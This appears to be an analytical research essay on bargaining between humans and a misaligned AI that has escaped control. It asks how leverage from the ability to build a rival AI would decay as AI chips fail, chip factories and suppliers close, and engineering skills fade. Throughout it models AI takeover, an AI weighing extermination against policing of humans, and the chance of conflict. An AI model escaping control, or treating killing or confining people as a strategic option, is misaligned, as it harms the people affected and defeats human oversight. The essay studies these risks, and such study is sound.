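# How human leverage over a misaligned AI erodes once people stop building rival AI

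## What would humans give up by promising not to build a rival AI?

An AI system is misaligned when its goals conflict with the goals of the people it affects. AI safety researchers have written a great deal about whether a powerful misaligned system would kill everyone, but much less about the case where it has escaped human control and holds great power while people are still alive and able to do it serious damage. The two sides might then fight or make a deal. One of the few things humans could offer in a deal is a promise not to build a rival AI.

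If humans kept their promise not to build a rival AI, they might eventually lose the ability to build one. Chips wear out, factories close or turn to other products, and engineers who no longer train large AI systems forget how, or die without teaching anyone. This loss could make the promise easier to believe, but it could also leave humans with no leverage over the AI if it stopped keeping its side. No single work appears to cover the whole question, so answering it means applying results from other fields, mainly the theory of why states go to war and the history of lost industrial skills. Results about states may not hold for an AI.

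### The two promises

The incumbent AI is the powerful misaligned system, and a rival AI is a second system that humans could build. In this scenario, the incumbent AI has escaped control but has not destroyed humanity, and it would lose something in a conflict with humans.

The last assumption needs the most defence. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that if everyone in a society like today's suddenly died, the AI would probably be doomed too. People still run the power stations, mines and chip factories that computers depend on. This argument weakens as the AI acquires machines that can do the same work, so it gives more reason to expect a damaging conflict early on than decades later.

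Under the deal, humans promise not to build a rival AI. The incumbent AI promises something in return, such as leaving people alive and letting them keep some territory or resources.

By promising not to build a rival AI, humans would give up a threat, so an AI would have reason to offer something in return. *The Problem*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case that AI poses an extinction risk, includes competition for control among the reasons a superintelligent AI would move against people. If nothing else, they could threaten it by building a second superintelligence with different goals. Nate Soares similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that humanity alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence, but the next superintelligence humanity builds could be a problem for it. The threat is awkward for humans to make because a rival AI might be as dangerous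 to them as the existing one, but the existing AI would still have to plan for it.

Behind the threat stands what can be called rival-building capacity. It has several parts:

- people who know how to design, train and debug very large AI systems
- knowledge, including papers, code and saved copies of trained models, along with everything that nobody has written down
- AI chips, the specialised processors that do the arithmetic of training
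- factories that make those chips, and the suppliers that equip the factories
- electricity on the scale of a large data centre
- organisations that can pay for all this and hold it together for as long as a project takes

This list is an inference from how companies build AI today. MIRI comes closest to it when it says that, to shut down frontier AI work, governments would need to identify the relevant parties, track the hardware, and confine the work to a limited number of monitored sites.

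Building a rival AI takes both working chips and people who still remember how to train a model on them, and either is of little use without the other. An outsider could check for a chip factory, which is a large building full of unusual machines, much more easily than for a few hundred people with the right skills.

### What the promise is worth

Political scientists have a simple model of why most conflicts end without a war. Two parties dispute a pot of resources. Fighting gives each a chance at the whole pot but destroys part of it, while a settlement gives each a guaranteed share and destroys nothing. James Fearon argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995) that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that rational states would both prefer to a risky and destructive fight. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the model to conflict between people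 and AI systems. He did not write specifically about promises not to build a rival AI, so applying the model to them is a further step.

The pot has size 1. Humans would win a fight with probability p, fighting would destroy a share d of the pot, and a deal would give humans a share x.

If humans fight, they win with probability p and then hold whatever is left, which is 1 − d. If they lose, they hold nothing. Fighting is therefore worth p(1 − d) to them on average, and they should refuse any deal that gives them less:

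x ≥ p(1 − d)

The incumbent AI wins with probability 1 − p, so fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d) to it. Under a deal it keeps 1 − x. It should accept only if

1 − x ≥ (1 − p)(1 − d)

Rearranging gives x ≤ 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d). Multiplying out the brackets turns the right-hand side into p + d − pd, or

x ≤ p(1 − d) + d

(Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − p)(1 − d). That is what the AI expects to get from fighting, which is a different quantity from the largest human share it would concede.)

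The bargaining range is the set of divisions between the two limits, which both sides prefer to open conflict. Its width is d, so as long as fighting destroys something, some division leaves both sides better off than a fight would.

Suppose humans have a one in ten chance of winning and a conflict would destroy a fifth of all resources, so p = 0.10 and d = 0.20. Humans expect 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08 of the original resources from fighting. The AI expects 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, so it would concede up to 0.28. Any human share between 0.08 and 0.28 is better for both sides than a conflict. If humans hold less than 0.08 and the AI won't offer them at least that much, they would do better to fight.

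If the human chance of winning falls to one in a hundred and the destruction stays the same, humans would settle for 0.008, and the AI would concede at most 0.208. The table adds a case in which the destruction falls too. All the numbers are illustrative, since nobody has estimates of p or d for a conflict of this kind.

| Human chance of winning (p) | Share destroyed (d) | Least that humans accept | Most that the AI concedes |
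| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.208 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0098 | 0.0298 |

A party's leverage is what it could gain for itself, or make the other side lose, if the deal broke down. The formula for the AI's limit, p(1 − d) + d, includes both parts. In the first row, 0.08 of the 0.28 comes from the chance that humans win, and the other 0.20 from the damage they would do even while losing. So a tenfold fall in the chance of winning lowers the most they could get by only about a quarter. Losing the ability to do damage lowers it much more, by about six sevenths from the second row to the third.

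A rival AI would contribute to both parts. It is plausibly the only way humans could win outright, and even a rival that lost might do a lot of damage first, or force the incumbent AI to divert a lot of resources to defence. People who could no longer train a large model might still be able to do damage in other ways, such as using nuclear weapons or sabotaging power lines and data centres. So as the capacity to build a rival decays, p should fall close to zero, and d should fall by however much of the expected damage came from the prospect of a rival. The size of that share matters a lot, but it is unknown.

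The model also treats d as a loss from a shared total, but the damage in a real conflict would fall unevenly. The most the AI would concede depends on its own losses, so it would have much less reason to make concessions if the destruction fell mainly on human cities.

### Why a deal that both sides prefer can still fail

A bargaining range does not guarantee a bargain. Fearon found essentially two ways in which rational parties could miss one.

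Humans and the AI may hold different information and have reasons to bluff about it. Suppose that humans put their chance of winning a conflict at 0.40, the AI puts it at 0.01, and both expect the conflict to destroy a fifth of what is at stake. Humans will demand at least a 0.32 share, the AI will offer at most 0.208, and no deal is possible. Goldstein expects disagreements like this to be common between people and AI systems, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and, before the first such conflict, there are no earlier ones to learn from. He also suspects that many people will go on thinking of AI as a docile servant, which amounts to putting their own chance of victory at 1.

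The other obstacle is a commitment problem, a situation in which both sides prefer a deal to conflict but at least one of them cannot rely on the other to keep it later. *Freeing Thucydides*, an essay mainly about states, gives the standard example. A country would save money by disarming, and its neighbours can promise not to take advantage, but once it has disarmed nothing stops them from breaking that promise. Citizens of a state avoid this problem because courts and police punish people who break contracts, but humanity and an incumbent AI have no such enforcer above them.

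Either side might later break its promise. Humans might build a rival in secret, or a later generation might decide that it never agreed to abstain. The incumbent AI might find that it no longer needs to keep its own promise once humans have grown weaker. Powell (2006) links commitment problems to large, rapid shifts in relative power of this kind. The problem is worse than in an ordinary treaty because keeping the promise not to build a rival helps weaken the human side.

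### Whether humans would have any leverage

All this assumes that the incumbent AI would rather bargain with humans than fight them. Soares thinks the ability to build a rival would get people killed. An AI could stop humans from building a competitor by policing them or by killing them, and he argues that killing is much easier. Policing would require monitoring pervasive enough to catch every attempt, even as people tried to subvert it.

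Goldstein's model has no term for policing, so suppose the AI must use a share m of the pot to hold humans to their promise not to build a rival. A deal that gives humans x then leaves the AI with 1 − x − m, so the most it would concede drops to p(1 − d) + d − m. In the example with p = 0.10 and d = 0.20, policing that uses 0.05 of the pot lowers the AI's limit from 0.28 to 0.23. If policing uses more than 0.20, the share a fight would destroy, no deal is acceptable to both sides. In this model, Soares's claim amounts to saying that m is larger than d.

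Commenters on his post disputed the size of m. One replied that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to every human using few resources compared with those needed to feed the humans. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked for numbers and guessed that killing everyone would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He also thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion. Soares answered that he did not think about this much, and that his post was about an AI wholly indifferent to people. He thought it unlikely that humans would live on in confinement, but did not claim to have worked through the details.

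If policing humanity takes as few resources as Christiano estimates, the reason Soares gives for an AI to kill people goes away. But an AI that can neutralise humanity with a trillionth of its resources has nothing to fear from a rival, so it has no reason to bargain for a promise not to build one. People might well survive, because, as Christiano stresses, even a very slight preference for keeping them alive would be enough to justify using those resources. They would owe their survival to that preference rather than to any leverage.

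Leverage could matter with weaker AIs, but Soares's argument is also strongest for them. Christiano allows that a weak AI may find it hard to make sure humans are no threat without killing them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* takes a similar view. It estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its long-run resources. Yet an AI without total dominance might improve its odds of holding on to power by exterminating most people, since they still threaten it a little. People's ability to build a rival therefore gives an AI a reason to negotiate and a reason to strike, and both reasons are strongest while the AI is weak.

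Matthew Barnett, who works at Mechanize, a startup that makes training environments for AI, expects humans and AIs to settle rather than fight. (Goldstein says an exchange between Barnett and Wei Dai partly inspired his paper *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*) Barnett argues that war usually leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would, and that the economic models behind this conclusion do not require the parties to share values or be equally strong. He adds that taking over the world may get easier even as its advantage over a profitable compromise shrinks. He does not regard peace as certain, and has put the chance that misaligned AI directly causes human extinction at around 5% if transformative AI arrives this century.

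He is right that weakness alone never closes the bargaining range, because its width is d whatever the value of p. But d might be small, and *AGI & War* gives an economic reason to expect this. The essay responds to the economist Garett Jones, who suggested that superintelligence need not mean doom, given that the powerful today mostly trade with the powerless. It replies that people are currently the most valuable thing in an economy and are hard to exploit by force. The United States could perhaps occupy Mexico, but it would destroy much of what makes Mexico worth having. Once AI can do the work, human labour is cheap and the value lies in land, minerals and machines, which a victor can simply take. Killing the losers then destroys very little of the value at stake, so nearly all of d would have to come from damage that humans inflict on purpose.

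A reply to Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that the AI would negotiate, but doubts that humans would get enough to live on. The AI would not give up more than it would lose in a conflict, and people need a lot of land. The reply estimates that housing everyone at the population density of Bangladesh would take over 5% of the world's land, and farming currently uses about a third of it. People would also need these resources early, when the AI is trying to expand and each resource it goes without slows its later growth. The reply doubts that humans could threaten enough damage to make the AI concede this much. It argues that even all the world's nuclear weapons would not be enough against an AI that had spread too widely for people to switch it off.

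Redwood Research's figure of under a billionth seems to contradict this because it is a share of everything the AI might eventually reach in space, while the reply counts only what is on Earth in the first years. A patient AI would consider the larger total, and keeping people alive would use a tiny share of it. Any damage people could do would also be tiny by comparison, unless it threatened the AI's whole future, as a successful rival would. An impatient AI would mind the early losses far more, though Redwood Research also thinks impatient AIs are more likely to accept deals. Neither measure settles the matter, which depends on whether the most that the AI would concede exceeds the least that people can live on.

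To see where that line falls in the model, suppose for illustration that keeping everyone alive takes 0.05 of the pot and policing takes nothing. The limits in the first two rows of the table, 0.28 and 0.208, are well above this, but the third, 0.0298, is below it. With the human chance of winning held at 0.01, the limit falls to 0.05 when d is about 0.04. If humans can destroy less than that, the AI does better by fighting than by giving up enough to keep the whole population alive, and the only deals left provide for just a fraction of it.

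Goldstein limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. He writes that it excludes systems dramatically stronger than people, because the costs of conflict shrink as the gap in power grows. In the formula, p and d both approach zero in this case, and so does the most that the AI would concede. Even if Barnett is right that a bargaining range always exists, the range can be too narrow to leave humans enough to live on. Humans who keep a promise not to build a rival while the incumbent AI continues to grow would move toward that limit, at a speed that depends partly on how long their chips, factories and skills last without use.

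## How fast would AI chips and chip factories become unusable?

AI chips, the factories that make them and the suppliers that equip those factories would all decay without use, but at very different speeds. Chips fail over years or decades, and they are the only one of the three for which good data exist. A factory can lose the ability to make good chips within hours of a power cut, and may need months to recover even if all its staff are still there. Its suppliers might go bankrupt after a year without orders, or survive for years.

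### Where the 9% failure rate comes from

Press reports often say that about 9% of AI chips fail each year. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025), for example, credits the figure to a Meta study of its Llama model. The study is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), but the number comes from somebody else's arithmetic. Meta trained its model on 16,384 H100s, which were then Nvidia's main GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI training). Over 54 days, 419 unexpected problems interrupted the job. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. The website Tom's Hardware, whose report TrendForce relays, scaled these up to a year:

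(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

It then multiplied by three to get 27% over three years. Compounding gives 25%, because chips that have already failed can't fail again. Meta's table also lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of all 419 interruptions, but 30.1% of 419 is 126. The counts add up to 419 only with 148, so the percentage is probably the mistake. Using 126 would lower the annual rate to about 8%.

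The bigger problem is that training can be interrupted without any chip dying. In this kind of training all the GPUs work in step, so one that hangs can stop the whole job, even if it works again after a reset. Meta's staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days, and software handled the other interruptions.

One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) traced 37 interruptions in a later Meta job to corrupted calculations on seven servers. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a server that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months.

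A machine can log a very large number of errors while losing few of its chips. The clearest example is Delta, an American research supercomputer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 errors there over 855 days. More than 60% were memory errors that the hardware had failed to contain, and a single GPU produced 99% of those. Another kind of memory fault, the double-bit error, hit six of Delta's 848 Nvidia Ampere GPUs, mostly during testing, and staff probably replaced those six. Other faults may have forced replacements too, and the Ampere GPUs were busy only about half the time, so these figures don't give a reliable estimate of how fast chips die under heavy load.

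Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* gives a still higher rate, one failure per 50,000 hours for each H100, or about 17% a year. Dividing the total GPU-hours of Meta's 54 days by all 419 interruptions gives almost the same number, so the rate appears to include software bugs and bad cables. That makes sense for estimating how often training will stop, which is Epoch AI's question, but the rate would be the wrong one for estimating how many chips will still work in ten years.

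### Evidence that chips last longer

Salpekar and colleagues also report newer data from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. High-bandwidth memory and faulty GPU computation caused 30% of these interruptions. If each server holds eight GPUs, applying the Tom's Hardware method to this data gives an annual GPU failure rate of about 3% instead of 9%.

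This does not mean that chips last three times as long as they did in 2024. Meta says it reduced the faults partly by aggressively isolating misbehaving GPUs, and a chip removed from the job can't interrupt it again. Another 18% of the interruptions came from devices attached to the servers' internal data connections, including some GPUs. If all of those devices were GPUs, the rate would be about 5%.

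The best data on GPU failures over a whole working life come from Titan, a US supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) uses records of 19,319 Titan GPUs, of which 4,220, or 22%, had at least one serious failure. The records cover two kinds of failure, memory errors and lost connections to the rest of the computer, and *Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes both as errors that can lead to replacement. If every GPU had run for seven years, this would be about 3.5% a year, but some ran for less time, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher. The figure also combines an older and a newer batch of GPUs, and *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) leaves out the newer batch to avoid biased estimates.

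Titan also shows how much cooling matters. Cold air entered at the bottom of each cabinet. According to software engineer Sean Goedecke's reading of Titan's survival curves in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, over 95% of GPUs in the coolest cage survived three years. After six years, more than 90% of the GPUs in that cage's best positions still worked, a loss of under 2% a year. In its worst positions, a little over 60% did, a loss of about 8% a year. Failure rates for the same model of chip in the same machine therefore covered most of the range that people now argue about.

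Goedecke wrote his post to rebut the claim that AI chips last three years at most. He traced the claim to a pseudonymous tweet quoting an unnamed Google architect, apparently from a paid interview. He cites Google's statement that some of its eight-year-old TPUs (AI chips it designed) were running at full utilisation. He also notes that the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia released in 2020. Finally, he found no sign that Summit, Titan's successor, needed a second set of its 27,000 GPUs during its six years of operation.

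Most of this evidence is weak. Goedecke acknowledges that Amazon might own a stock of unused A100s and swap them in, and finding no record of a purchase doesn't show how many chips failed. He also cites an anonymous commenter on the forum Hacker News, who said that under 20% of the GPUs in a university cluster had failed in six years. Losing exactly 20% in six years is 3.6% a year. An anonymous comment is a poor basis for an estimate by itself, but this one agrees fairly well with Titan and with the newer Meta data.

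### How many chips would be left

If a fraction r of the surviving chips fails each year, the share left after t years is (1 − r)^t. This is the retention rate, the share of a capacity that remains after a given period. With r at 9% and at 3.6%:

| Years without new chips | 9% fail each year | 3.6% fail each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 62% | 83% |
| 10 | 39% | 69% |
| 20 | 15% | 48% |
| 30 | 6% | 33% |

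Half the chips would fail within about 7 years at the higher rate and about 19 years at the lower one. The higher rate, 9%, counts interruptions as permanent failures, so the lower rate seems closer to the truth for well-cooled chips. But the range from Titan's cabinets is a reason not to dismiss the higher rate.

How long humans could still build a rival also depends on how many chips they start with. Suppose they need 100,000 working GPUs, roughly the scale that Salpekar and colleagues describe, and have a million when the deal begins. If they lost 9% of them a year, they would be down to 100,000 after 24 years. At 3.6% a year, it would take 62 years. If they started with only 200,000, they would have 7 years at the higher rate or 19 at the lower.

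Some people have proposed halting the production of AI chips to slow AI development. A halt would stop the stock from growing, but by this arithmetic most of the existing chips could still be working ten years later. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay on delaying the computer simulation of brains by regulating chip factories, argues that ending research would freeze chips at roughly their current quality. Destroying the factories, it argues, would leave the knowledge of little practical use, because people could make chips only by hand in small quantities. Even then, the chips already sold would keep working until they failed.

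The sum leaves out several things, some of which would lengthen the life of the stock:

- **Changing failure rates.** The formula assumes that r never changes. On Delta, most of the uncontained and double-bit memory errors appeared during early testing, and TrendForce passes on a warning that GPUs will probably fail more often after a year of heavy use. If failures accelerate with age, the 20-year and 30-year figures are too high.
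- **Storage.** All these rates come from chips in service. A chip that is switched off avoids the heat and current that cause much of the wear, which matters to anyone who wants to keep a reserve on purpose. Damp can still corrode its contacts, and other parts of the server age on the shelf. Nobody has yet stored a modern AI server for 20 years to find out.
- **Repairs.** Technicians could take power supplies, fans and cables from dead servers. They couldn't easily replace high-bandwidth memory, the most common cause of interruptions in Meta's newer data, because manufacturers bond it into the same package as the processor. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* suggests giving unreliable machines shorter jobs, or running them at lower speed if that makes them fail less.
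- **Everything around the chips.** Network switches and cables caused 35 of the 419 interruptions in the Llama 3 job. Solid-state drives caused 30 in the newer one, many of them because of a firmware bug that left drives unable to write data. Cooling pumps and power equipment wear out too, although an ordinary industrial economy could probably replace those more easily than it could replace GPUs.

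Old chips would also interrupt a job more often, but software can limit the time lost. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) describes a ByteDance job on more than 10,000 GPUs that recovered from over 100 failures in several weeks. At 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole job stops for 10 minutes to restart each time, it does useful work only 44% of the time. They raised this to 80% by restarting only the affected group of GPUs while the others kept running. A rival project with worn-out chips could do the same if it still had people who knew how to write the software.

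### Why a chip loses its value before it fails

Much of the argument about the lifespan of AI chips is about accounting. AFP quotes the financial analyst Gil Luria as saying that chips lose 85 to 90% of their market value within three to four years. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, the lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar reports that the price of renting an H100 fell from over $8 an hour to around $2.50, and to $2.10 by December 2025. He attributes this to new chips doing more work per unit of electricity, so that a data centre with a limited power supply earns more by replacing old chips that still work. Goedecke says that Titan, too, could have kept running, but its owners preferred to spend the money on Summit.

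If humans stopped making AI chips, the old ones would stay useful until they broke, because there would be nothing to replace them with. Better software might even make them faster for a while. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites an estimate by the research firm Alpine Macro that software improvements make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. If 9% of chips failed each year, that speedup would make up for roughly 7 to 12 years of failures.

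But the incumbent AI might not stop making chips. A rival would have to compete with it, so what matters then is how much computing power humans have relative to the AI. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) has a formula for a similar problem, in which hardware fails permanently at a rate λ while the best new hardware improves at a rate g. The value of the old hardware relative to the frontier, after t years, is

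e^(−(λ + g)t)

so obsolescence has the same effect as a higher failure rate. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that performance in a number format common in AI (16-bit) doubled every 1.43 years. This makes g about 0.49, while λ is 0.09 or 0.04 for the two failure rates in the table. After five years, the human stock would have 6 or 7% of the computing power of an equally large stock of new chips. After ten it would have about half of one per cent or less.

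Physical wear hardly matters in this case, because even chips that never failed would fall to less than 1% of the frontier in ten years. But the incumbent AI might not keep up Nvidia's pace, especially while it still depends on factories that humans run, and a rival doesn't need to match the incumbent chip for chip to do a lot of damage. Still, humans who judged their leverage only by how many of their chips worked would overestimate it, possibly by a factor of a hundred.

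### Why an idle factory is hard to restart

A leading-edge chip factory puts each silicon wafer through hundreds of steps over months. The machines drift as parts wear and residue builds up, so engineers keep measuring test wafers and correcting the settings. The air and water have to be extremely clean. *Slowing Moore's Law* says some plants have over 40 miles of pipes for purified water, and one needs 55 to 65 megawatts of power. When the power fails, filtration stops, dust settles, half-processed wafers spoil, and chemicals stay in pipes where they shouldn't. Engineers then have to clean and retest the machines before they can trust the output.

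Chip factories have taken about one to three months to recover from short accidents. In June 2019, a 13-minute power cut hit the flash-memory plants that Toshiba Memory and Western Digital shared in Yokkaichi, Japan, and the plants took about a month to return to full operation. Samsung's plant in Austin, Texas, lost power during a winter storm in February 2021. It took about six weeks to return to near-normal output, and Samsung put the loss at 300 to 400 billion won, or roughly $270 to $360 million. The following month, a fire damaged part of a Renesas plant in Naka, Japan. Renesas restarted production after four weeks but took about three months to reach its previous output.

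These companies still had their staff, their customers and suppliers eager to help. A factory that closed because of a deal with an AI might have none of these after ten years. There seems to be no documented case of a leading-edge plant resuming production after standing idle for years with its machines in place, so any estimate for such a restart has to rely on cases that are only partly similar.

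Intel's Fab 42 in Arizona still needed about three years of work and most of its total cost after the building was in place. Intel stopped work on it in January 2014, after about $1 billion of construction. In 2017 it announced that it would spend another $7 billion to finish the plant, which began production in 2020.

However, chipmaking equipment does not necessarily become unusable as soon as a factory stops. When the memory maker Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, Texas Instruments bought equipment from its closed factory in Virginia for $172.5 million, installed it in an unused building in Texas, and was shipping chips from there the next year. Those were analogue chips, which are much easier to make than AI processors, and the machines had been idle for only months.

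A rough guess from these cases is that restarting a factory would take months if it had closed recently and its staff were still available. After several idle years, it might take one to three years, assuming all the suppliers were still in business. Factories decay much faster than chips at first, but their decay is more reversible because they can be cleaned, whereas a dead GPU can't be repaired.

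### What happens when suppliers disappear

The assumption about suppliers may be the weakest part of that guess. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with very short-wavelength light. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, makes them. Each machine produces its light by firing a laser at tens of thousands of drops of molten tin every second, and ASML's engineers work at customers' factories to keep the machines running. ASML relies on Zeiss for the mirrors and Trumpf for the lasers.

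If the leading-edge factories closed, ASML would lose its customers for these machines, and its suppliers would lose theirs. Rebuilding this supply chain could take much longer than building a factory. ASML delivered its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers started using the technology for mass production only around 2019. A second attempt, which nobody has tried, should go faster because people would know that the technology works and might have old machines to take apart.

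A factory that depends on many irreplaceable suppliers is fragile. Suppose it needs 20 of them, and each has a 2% chance of closing in any year, independently of the rest. The chance that all 20 are still open after ten years is 0.98^200, which is less than 2%. These numbers are invented, and the calculation overstates the danger by ignoring that factories can stockpile parts and engineers can copy some products. But 2% is also a very low closure rate for companies that have lost most of their customers. Governments could pay the suppliers to stay open, but the incumbent AI would easily notice, and the payments would be hard to explain as anything but preparation to build a rival.

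### Could factories for phones and cars preserve the capacity?

Humans who gave up building a rival AI would still want phones and cars, and both need chips. If the deal let the factories that make those chips stay open, much less chipmaking capacity would decay.

Phones are the better case because the processors in expensive phones come from the same kind of production lines as AI chips, and those lines use ASML's machines. Keeping those lines running would keep ASML and most of the other suppliers in business. A factory that makes phone processors could also make AI processors once it had a design and the masks, which are the patterned plates used to print it. The main things missing would be high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor, because phones need neither.

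Car chips would preserve much less, since most of them use older processes that don't need extreme-ultraviolet machines. Many more companies can run those processes. *Slowing Moore's Law* reproduces a 2012 chart with 20 manufacturers able to make chips at 130 nanometres, an old process even then, and only five at 20 to 22 nanometres, then the newest. This makes the older factories harder to lose and harder for an AI to monitor. Their chips would be slower, though it is uncertain by how much. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 32-bit performance doubled every 1.67 years, or about 64-fold in ten years. Going back to a ten-year-old process should reduce performance by less than that, because part of the improvement came from better designs, which humans could keep.

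The economic objection is that phones might not pay for leading-edge factories. Kshirsagar puts Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue at over $115 billion, and the factories would lose all the chip orders behind that revenue. *Slowing Moore's Law* argues that only products with the largest sales can support the most advanced processes. This is a good reason to expect progress to slow, but a weaker one to expect existing production lines to close. Phones and ordinary computers supported several generations of leading-edge factories before the AI boom, and a factory that has already paid for its machines can keep running on lower sales than would justify building a new one.

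So the counterpoint mostly holds for phones and only partly for cars. An open phone-chip factory might cut the time needed to make new AI chips from many years to perhaps one or two. The incumbent AI could work this out too, and might insist on closing such factories or putting its own monitors inside. It would have less reason to close them while it still needed human-run factories for its own chips. Factories that stayed open would also keep their engineers in practice, which a stockpile of old GPUs would not.

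## How fast would the skills and institutional knowledge fade?

Economists have measured how fast organisations lose skill when production slows, mostly in shipyards and aircraft factories. Their estimates range from nearly all of it within a year to none. Nobody seems to have measured this at AI companies, so any estimate for them must be based on evidence from these industries or from nuclear weapons laboratories, which have worried about losing skills for decades.

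### Forgetting in shipyards and aircraft factories

Workers who build many copies of the same ship or plane get faster at it. Economists usually describe this with the formula

L = A × E^(−b)

where L is the labour needed for one unit, E is the organisation's experience, and A and b are constants estimated from data. In the older version, E is simply the number of units built so far, so it can never fall. The newer version lets experience fade:

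E(this month) = δ × E(last month) + units built last month

Here δ is the monthly retention rate. If production stops, the share of experience left after n months is δ^n.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) introduced this version in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings* to study Liberty ships, the cargo ships that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge gained through production depreciates rapidly. The essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* gives their estimate as a loss of 15 to 25% a month. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have between 3 and 14% of its experience left after a year.

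Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, studied the same ships again using records from the US National Archives. He found much less forgetting, and thought the true rate might well be zero. The essay also quotes the physicist César Hidalgo, who puts Thompson's estimate at 3 to 6% a month and says that an idle yard would therefore lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right for a rate of 6%, but at 3% it would take almost two years.

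The best-known case outside shipbuilding is Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. *Learning and Forgetting*, by Benkard, uses the labour hours for 238 of the 250 TriStars that Lockheed built between 1970 and 1984. Output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which makes forgetting easier to detect than in steady military production. Over the first 112 planes, the hours per plane fell as the older formula predicts, to about a sixth of the first plane's. Then they rose again, even though Lockheed's cumulative output was still growing. A monthly retention rate of 0.96 explained both the fall and the rise.

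| Study | Product | Monthly retention rate | Experience left after an idle year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argote and colleagues | Liberty ships | 0.75 to 0.85 | 3 to 14% |
| Thompson, as Hidalgo reports him | Liberty ships | 0.94 to 0.97 | 48 to 69% |
| Benkard | L-1011 | 0.96 | 61% |

A company that has lost 39% of its experience can still build planes, but each one takes more labour. Benkard estimated b at 0.63, so one idle year would raise the labour per plane by about 36%. After about six idle years, the formula puts the labour back at six times its lowest level, which is what Lockheed needed to build the first plane. If the formula holds over such a long gap, which these data can't test, a company that forgets everything it learned in production would need as much labour as it did at the start, but it would already have a complete set of drawings.

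The estimates differ partly because nobody can observe forgetting directly. Economists infer it when a unit takes more labour than past production would predict, so anything else that raises the labour needed after a slow period can look like forgetting. A shipyard that switches to a more complicated ship needs more hours even if its workers remember everything. Thompson could adjust for changes in what the yards were building, which is probably one reason he found less forgetting.

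Other economists have made a similar objection to the L-1011 result. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011) describes work by Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski, two of whom had analysed costs at the rival manufacturer McDonnell Douglas. They added strikes, parts shortages and grounded aircraft to the model. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines sometimes demand parts from unfinished planes to repair the ones they own. The model then closely matched the costs of the McDonnell Douglas MD-80 without organisational forgetting. When they applied it to the L-1011, forgetting played a much smaller role, although they had no Lockheed data on parts shortages and used a substitute. They also found that costs at both companies soon returned to normal after strikes. But managers and supervisors kept working through those strikes, so the quick recovery is weak evidence about a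 project on which everyone has stopped work for ten years.

Staff turnover also matters. Under Lockheed's union contract, senior workers could claim better jobs that became vacant and displace junior workers during layoffs, so a single opening might lead to ten people changing jobs. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (2011) finds that turnover at ambulance companies did twice as much damage as individual workers getting rusty. By contrast, *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* reports virtually no loss of knowledge over seven years of projects at an architectural engineering firm. An AI laboratory is probably more like the architectural firm than the aircraft factory, since most of its work is design and its staff write a lot of it down, but that is a guess by analogy.

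Another reason not to apply the factory rates to humanity as a whole is that the experienced workers Lockheed laid off kept the skills that Lockheed lost. Benkard notes that companies often can't get the same people back when production picks up, but a government that had decided to build a rival AI would presumably try harder than Lockheed did, and could offer more. So the factory rates may be a fair guide to how fast a working team breaks up, but they exaggerate how fast the skills disappear, which takes decades as people get too rusty, retire or die.

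### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

People often say that nobody can uninvent the bomb because the knowledge will always exist. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that this is only partly true. Physics textbooks will survive, but building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people hold and pass on through practice instead of documents. If design stopped and the last designers died without training successors, their tacit knowledge would die with them. Anyone who later wanted a bomb would have to reinvent much of it. (Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.)

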